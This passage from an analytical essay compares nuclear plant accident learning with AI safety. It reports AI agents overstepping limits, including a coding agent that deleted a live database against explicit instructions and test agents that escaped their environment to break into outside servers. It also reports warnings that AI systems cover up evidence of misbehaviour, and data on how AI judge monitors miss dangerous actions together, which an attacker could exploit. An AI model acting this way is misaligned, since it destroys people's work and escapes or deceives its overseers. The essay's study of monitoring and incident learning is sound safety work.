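Two of the judges, both made by Anthropic, each missed 10.5 per cent of the dangerous actions. If they had failed independently, about 1.1 per cent of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2 per cent did. In the formula above, adapted for two safeguards, that corresponds to a beta factor of about 0.46. The rules alone missed 13.4 per cent, more than either judge. But the rules combined with one of the judges missed only 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if the two failed independently.

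Combining AI judges from different companies did not clearly work better than combining judges from the same company. Yang could not establish why the judges' errors overlapped. Some actions may be hard for any model to assess, and estimates of how much of the overlap this explained ranged from 32 to 62 per cent, depending on the method.

Yang found no sign that the rules' errors overlapped with the judges', but the sample was too small to prove independence. The rules also missed 53 per cent of a set of actions they had not been written for. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The result is good evidence for combining different kinds of safeguard against ordinary mistakes, but weak evidence that this would stop a determined opponent.

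### Whether AI has a favourable geometry

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers should follow the nuclear industry in moving from added safety devices to designs that are safe in themselves. Developers first train a model on a vast collection of text, which gives it most of its abilities, and try to give it good values afterwards. The paper compares this to early reactors, whose designers relied on external devices to control inherent weaknesses.

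Their alternative, "model raising", would rewrite the training text from the viewpoint of a single narrator, so that a model learned values and abilities together from the start. A novel might begin with the narrator sitting down to read it, and a lesson on forestry might come from a kind grandfather who cares about the woods. Simple material would come before difficult dilemmas. Aydin and colleagues hope that values learned this way would be much harder to separate from the model's abilities, and so harder for a user to bypass.

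The proposal includes no experiments, and the comparison with reactors overstates what it could achieve. An engineer can calculate how narrow a pipe must be to be safe and then measure it, but nobody knows of a property of training text, or of anything else in a model's design, that rules out dangerous behaviour in the same way. A model trained on good examples might still apply them badly in a situation unlike any of them.

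The proposal could also introduce a new common cause of failure. There is far too much text for people to rewrite, so existing models would have to do it. Aydin and colleagues argue that those models would behave well with no malicious users around. That addresses manipulation, but if the rewriting model's values were subtly wrong, the new model would probably learn the same error.

Other designs try to remove the hazard more directly. Dung and Mai discuss Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals, and so would have no reason to deceive anyone. But goals might emerge anyway in a capable enough system, and people could still misuse its answers. Dung and Mai also expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would discourage companies from building it. Favourable vessels met similar resistance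 because they reduced output, but plants could still make plutonium with them. The surest design for AI would be far less useful. Dung and Mai observe that systems no better than those of 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, but hardly anyone would accept that limit.

For narrower hazards, AI does have something like favourable geometry. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The agent's supplier responded by automatically separating test data from live data, making changes easier to undo, and adding a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. An agent with no access to live data cannot delete it, whatever the agent misunderstands or intends. This protection is strong, but it covers only the harms somebody thought to block, and it lasts only while the separation holds; a setup error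 removed this kind of separation in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

### What diverse safeguards can still do

Without a design that rules out the hazard, developers have to rely on imperfect safeguards, which are still worth having. In the example with a beta factor of 0.1, three safeguards failed together once in 1,000 times. That is far worse than the one in a million expected if they failed independently, but ten times better than a single safeguard. Aydin and colleagues similarly argue that their proposal could add a layer to existing methods, though they concede it might not be enough alone.

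The choice of safeguard matters more than the number. Yang took each possible set of three from four AI judges, then added either the remaining judge or the rules. Over the four sets, the added judge caught 22 dangerous actions that the others had let through, and the rules caught 86. Counting a referral to a human as a catch narrows the gap to 21 versus 31. Testing a safeguard by itself can also mislead. An extra pack of rules cut the filter's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that the three judges had let through.

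Ghanem recommends mathematical proofs, where available, and software tools that do not learn from data, such as memory-error checkers. These do not share a language model's blind spots, but they can check only what somebody has specified, and they would not help if the specification were wrong.

Human reviewers can supply a different kind of judgement from an AI model's, but they may adopt the model's mistakes if they read its verdict first. Ghanem therefore wants reviewers to reach their own view before seeing the verdict. The workers at Tokaimura had no independent second opinion, because the company and the regulator had started from the same assumption.

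## Whether AI developers can learn from accidents as nuclear plants did

By the time of the Tokaimura accident in 1999, engineers had known for about forty years how to prevent one like it. They had learned from earlier accidents, and such accidents became much rarer after the mid-1960s. AI developers have begun to have accidents too, but their technology changes much faster than plutonium chemistry did.

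### How long the plants took to learn

The 22 accidents in the Los Alamos review fall into three periods:

| Period | Russia | United States | Elsewhere | Accidents per year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1956 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1957–1965 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 1966–1999 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 3 |

For about the first decade of work with large amounts of plutonium and enriched uranium, nobody reported an accident in a process plant. McLaughlin and colleagues think this was probably because operations were still small. Output then grew quickly, and around 1960 Russia and the United States were each having about one accident a year. After the mid-1960s the rate fell to about one every ten years.

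Early nuclear plants may have had more accidents than the record shows. Investigators might never have heard of the 1953 accident at Mayak if one of the operators had not fallen ill, and a weaker burst of radiation could have gone unnoticed.

McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the later improvement to several changes. Managers paid for criticality specialists, safer vessels, and experiments to measure more critical masses. Scientists who deliberately set off chain reactions in experiments knew the danger firsthand, and some of them wrote guidance for the plants on their own initiative. An American *Nuclear Safety Guide* appeared in 1957, and national standards followed in the mid-1960s.

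Chance cannot explain the improvement, since at the 1957–1965 rate there would have been more than fifty accidents between 1966 and 1999. Lower output explains at most part of it. The United States began closing production reactors in 1964, but the Soviet Union kept making plutonium on a large scale into the 1980s, and its accidents became rarer too.

Mayak handled its accident of December 1965 far better than the one in 1953. When a mislabelled batch started a chain reaction, the nearest alarm sounded and the operator left, as his training required. More alarms followed, and everyone went to an underground tunnel. Staff watched the instruments from a building 50 metres away and saw the reaction restart every 15 to 20 minutes. Between bursts, two operators went in for no more than a minute each to open the vessel. An engineer then dropped in a ball of cadmium foil, which absorbs neutrons,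 and the reaction stopped permanently. None of the three received more than 3 millisieverts.

But the learning was uneven. Only three years later, at the same site, a shift supervisor tricked his way back into an evacuated room and received a fatal dose of radiation.

### Tokaimura

The licence agreement for JCO's fuel plant at Tokaimura stated that a criticality accident was not a credible event. The plant had gamma-ray alarms, but they were not part of a criticality alarm system. The alarms got people out of the buildings, but radiation at the assembly point was far above normal, so everyone had to move again. Experts had to bring neutron detectors from other nuclear sites nearby.

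About four and a half hours into the accident, the dose rate at the nearest part of the site boundary was around 5 millisieverts an hour. The mayor advised people living within 350 metres to leave. Cooling water around the vessel was helping to keep the reaction going, so after midnight teams of three took turns trying to drain it through pipes outside the building. They forced out the last of it with argon gas. None of the roughly 200 evacuated residents received more than 25 millisieverts, but this was the first accident of its kind to measurably expose the public.

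Workers had poured uranium solution into unsuitable containers before, at Y-12 in 1958 and at Wood River Junction in 1964. JCO's staff seldom had cause to think about those cases, because most of the site handled uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, and the company used the building where the accident happened only for occasional special projects. The rarity of such accidents may even have contributed to this one, because a small company has little reason to prepare for something that happens once every several years worldwide.

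The Los Alamos review was almost ready to print when the accident happened, and it was held back to add the case. The knowledge needed to prevent the accident already existed, but someone also had to pass it on to the staff at each new plant and to each new generation of staff.

### What this kind of learning requires

Nuclear plant operators could learn from accidents because people usually noticed them, nearly everyone survived them, and investigators could work out what had happened. Uranium also behaved the same way in 1999 as in 1945, so a pipe narrow enough to prevent a chain reaction in a given solution would still prevent one decades later.

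Even modest changes could make old precautions inadequate. In 1965 the Electrostal fuel plant near Moscow was processing more highly enriched uranium than before, and its staff planned to add a filter to keep uranium powder out of the vacuum system, but they could not install it before production restarted. Twelve days after the restart, with one of the existing filters missing and another loose, powder that had collected in the system started a chain reaction.

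AI developers have survived all their accidents so far, but they do not always notice them promptly. Anthropic did not find a January break-in until August 2026. A nuclear chain reaction could also go unnoticed in a building without detectors, but it could not erase a detector's log. In October, however, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should protect the tools that record what their systems do as carefully as other critical security equipment.

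Finding the cause can also be harder. Investigators of the 2026 break-ins could identify the setup error that connected a test to the internet, but it is less clear what in a model's training led it to give so little weight to signs that the systems it attacked were real.

### How quickly AI changes

Hatz notes that critics of the nuclear analogy point to AI's fast and uncertain development. One measure of that speed is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

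In 1958 the managers at Los Alamos expected to wait six to eight months for safer pipes. On the current trend, the length of task that AI can complete would grow three- to fivefold in that time. Mayak took two to three years to replace most of its process equipment after the 1965 accident. If the trend lasted that long, task length would grow 100- to 1,000-fold.

The pace seems fairly reliable for the kind of task METR uses. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, although the time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. If the doubling time of 3.6 months were off by 10 per cent, time horizons would grow between eightfold and thirteenfold a year. ErnestScribbler could not test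 whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would bias the result.

Progress on everyday work may be slower than forecasts based on METR's measure suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these forecasts with internal data from two AI companies. The forecast length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. METR's estimate is therefore better evidence about well-defined tasks than about the less clearly defined work that makes up most jobs.

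Some lessons will still apply after a tenfold increase in task length. Lessons about the people and equipment around a model should last longer than lessons about the model itself. A developer that learned in July to check whether a test network has a route to the internet will still need to check next year, whatever the model. But a finding that its model could not escape from a particular test environment may not hold for the next release.

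AI developers can also correct some mistakes much faster than nuclear plants could. An engineer may be able to close a network connection in an afternoon, whereas Mayak had to build and install hundreds of kilograms of steel. It is harder to find out what needs correcting before the next model arrives.

### After the summer's break-ins

In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI brought in METR to investigate and that METR published a detailed report in late August.

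METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident on 30 September. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise on OpenAI's internal monitoring. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, looked for weaknesses and found several new ones. Anthropic had allowed a similar exercise on its own systems before the summer.

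An OpenAI spokesperson told the news site Axios that the company has also adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

The companies responded faster and more openly than Britain did after the Windscale fire, when the government kept the inquiry's report secret for thirty years. But the companies chose these measures themselves, and their brief statements to Axios give outsiders little to check. Nuclear safety guidance also began with volunteers and became formal standards within about ten years, which is a very long time at AI's current pace.

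### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows that an outside investigator can now learn a lot about an AI developer, though the public may see little of it. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main conclusion that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

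Anthropic removed most of the key evidence to keep it from competitors, but it let METR publish its conclusion and disclose that evidence had been removed. METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from August that shows why the details matter. Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence sounded much more certain than the private one, although it was not false.

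Companies have sometimes withheld less. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where it noted otherwise. But the November assessment dealt with how to do AI research faster, which competitors would find more useful than the subject of METR's report, the risk from misaligned agents.

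Anthropic's reason is plausible, but secrecy also keeps others from learning from accidents. The first edition of the Los Alamos review, in 1967, contained no Russian accidents, and American and Russian specialists did not begin exchanging information until the early 1990s, so American engineers waited decades for the details of thirteen process accidents. Even so, nuclear specialists began publishing collections of critical mass data in the late 1950s, during the arms race. AI companies could similarly try to separate the information others need for safety from the information that would help them compete, though with research speed the two may be largely the same.

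Outside review can still have some effect. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not its observations of current ones.

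### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI is relevant to whether AI companies follow the Los Alamos review's advice to put learning ahead of punishment. By the start of October, the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan reports that OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust.

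The researchers rejected that account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from the material he shared. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs because they put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

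OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It gave no further details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person works on safety. The case also differs from the self-reporting McLaughlin and colleagues had in mind, because the researchers were not admitting to an accident.

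The dismissals may affect other employees regardless of who is right in the dispute. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who does not know which conversation with METR was forbidden may avoid talking to METR at all. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an outside investigator. METR published its exercise on OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, after the dismissals, which is some evidence that their cooperation survived the dispute.

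### What employees told Axios

In November Mills reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. The sources said that these models are far more capable than the public ones and that the companies have struggled to control them in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want to stop training new models. Some also fear that executives will put profit first.

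Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI responded by pointing to its new safety requirements.

The report is good evidence that serious doubts exist inside both companies, but weak evidence of how common they are. Anonymous sources who speak to a journalist are not a random sample of staff, and "many" could mean a small share of a large company.

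Some senior people in AI discuss the danger in public, unlike the Mayak supervisor, who tried to correct a problem before his managers could discover it. In September the head of alignment research at Anthropic wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. The leaders of these companies have evidently heard about the danger, but so had the managers at Los Alamos in 1958, who kept using their large tanks anyway.

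### Whether a disaster would lead to reform

Some people hope that an "AI Chernobyl", an accident too large to ignore, would finally lead governments to act. The nuclear record partly supports this hope, since the Windscale fire led to Britain's first law on nuclear installations and to an inspectorate.

*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, predicts a less useful reaction to an AI disaster. In the early 1970s more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, and by 1984 nearly two thirds opposed expansion. The article cites statistical work associating the accident with a 72 per cent decline in reactor construction worldwide. After Chernobyl, countries were more than 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants than before.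 The article warns that an AI disaster would likewise bring heavy restrictions and allow China to overtake the United States.

Those figures probably overstate the effect of the accidents. American utilities had been cancelling reactor orders since the mid-1970s, largely because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. People also disagree about whether a halt would be bad. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to prohibit research towards superintelligence, would presumably welcome one.

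The production accidents led to reforms that drew less public attention, partly because they mostly hurt a few workers inside the plants. But those reforms came only after many accidents. The first accident changed practice so little that fifteen more followed within thirteen years. By the end of 1965, the sixteen accidents had killed six people.

Relying on AI companies to learn from disasters is dangerous, because a severe accident might do irreversible damage on a vast scale. Nobody knows how likely that is, but suppose, for illustration, that the chance were one in twenty for each severe accident. The chance of getting through sixteen of them without such damage would be 0.95^16, or about 44 per cent. If developers could learn enough from four, it would be about 81 per cent. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, even the first severe failure would kill everyone, so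 nobody could learn from it.

Developers therefore have good reason to learn as much as they can from accidents that do little damage. Just Security recommends a central US system for reporting AI incidents, so that the government can see patterns and write narrower rules. Such a system would collect events like the break-ins of 2026. How useful these are as warnings depends on whether a more dangerous failure would have similar causes. A future model might well exploit the same careless network setup, but a model that deliberately hid its aims could fail in a way unlike any of these incidents.

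### Stopping work without a reading

The power to stop work, which the Los Alamos review recommended, helps only people who can recognise a hazard. It would have helped the three workers at Tokaimura little, because they had already poured in six batches safely and had no reason to think the seventh was different.

Many AI employees have the opposite difficulty, because they are worried but cannot point to a measurement that shows when to stop. A manager who wants to continue can ask for proof of danger, and the employee may have none. It is also unclear when to resume. A plant could restart once its specialists had shown that k, the neutron ratio, would stay below 1, but a company that paused because its staff were uneasy might find them just as uneasy a month later.

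Managers can partly solve this by treating a missing reading as a reason to stop. Before the telephone mix-up at Mayak in 1965, staff moved the batch on without waiting for the laboratory to report how much uranium it contained. A rule that no batch could move without a written result would have stopped the job, even though nobody yet suspected anything unusual about the material.

An AI company could adopt similar rules, pausing if a required test was unfinished, its monitoring system had stopped recording, or nobody could explain a surprising result. Staff would not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and they would know what had to happen before work resumed. Anthropic's delay to allow for more security seems to have been a pause of this kind.

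Such rules would not catch a dangerous model that passed every test while all the equipment was working. An employee's judgement might then be the only warning, and it would sometimes be wrong. A short pause might waste a few days of computing time, but that would be worthwhile if pauses occasionally prevented a disaster. However, if employees stopped work every week and no one ever found a problem, managers would probably start to ignore them, much as operators at the Idaho plant learned to wait for the second or third alarm.
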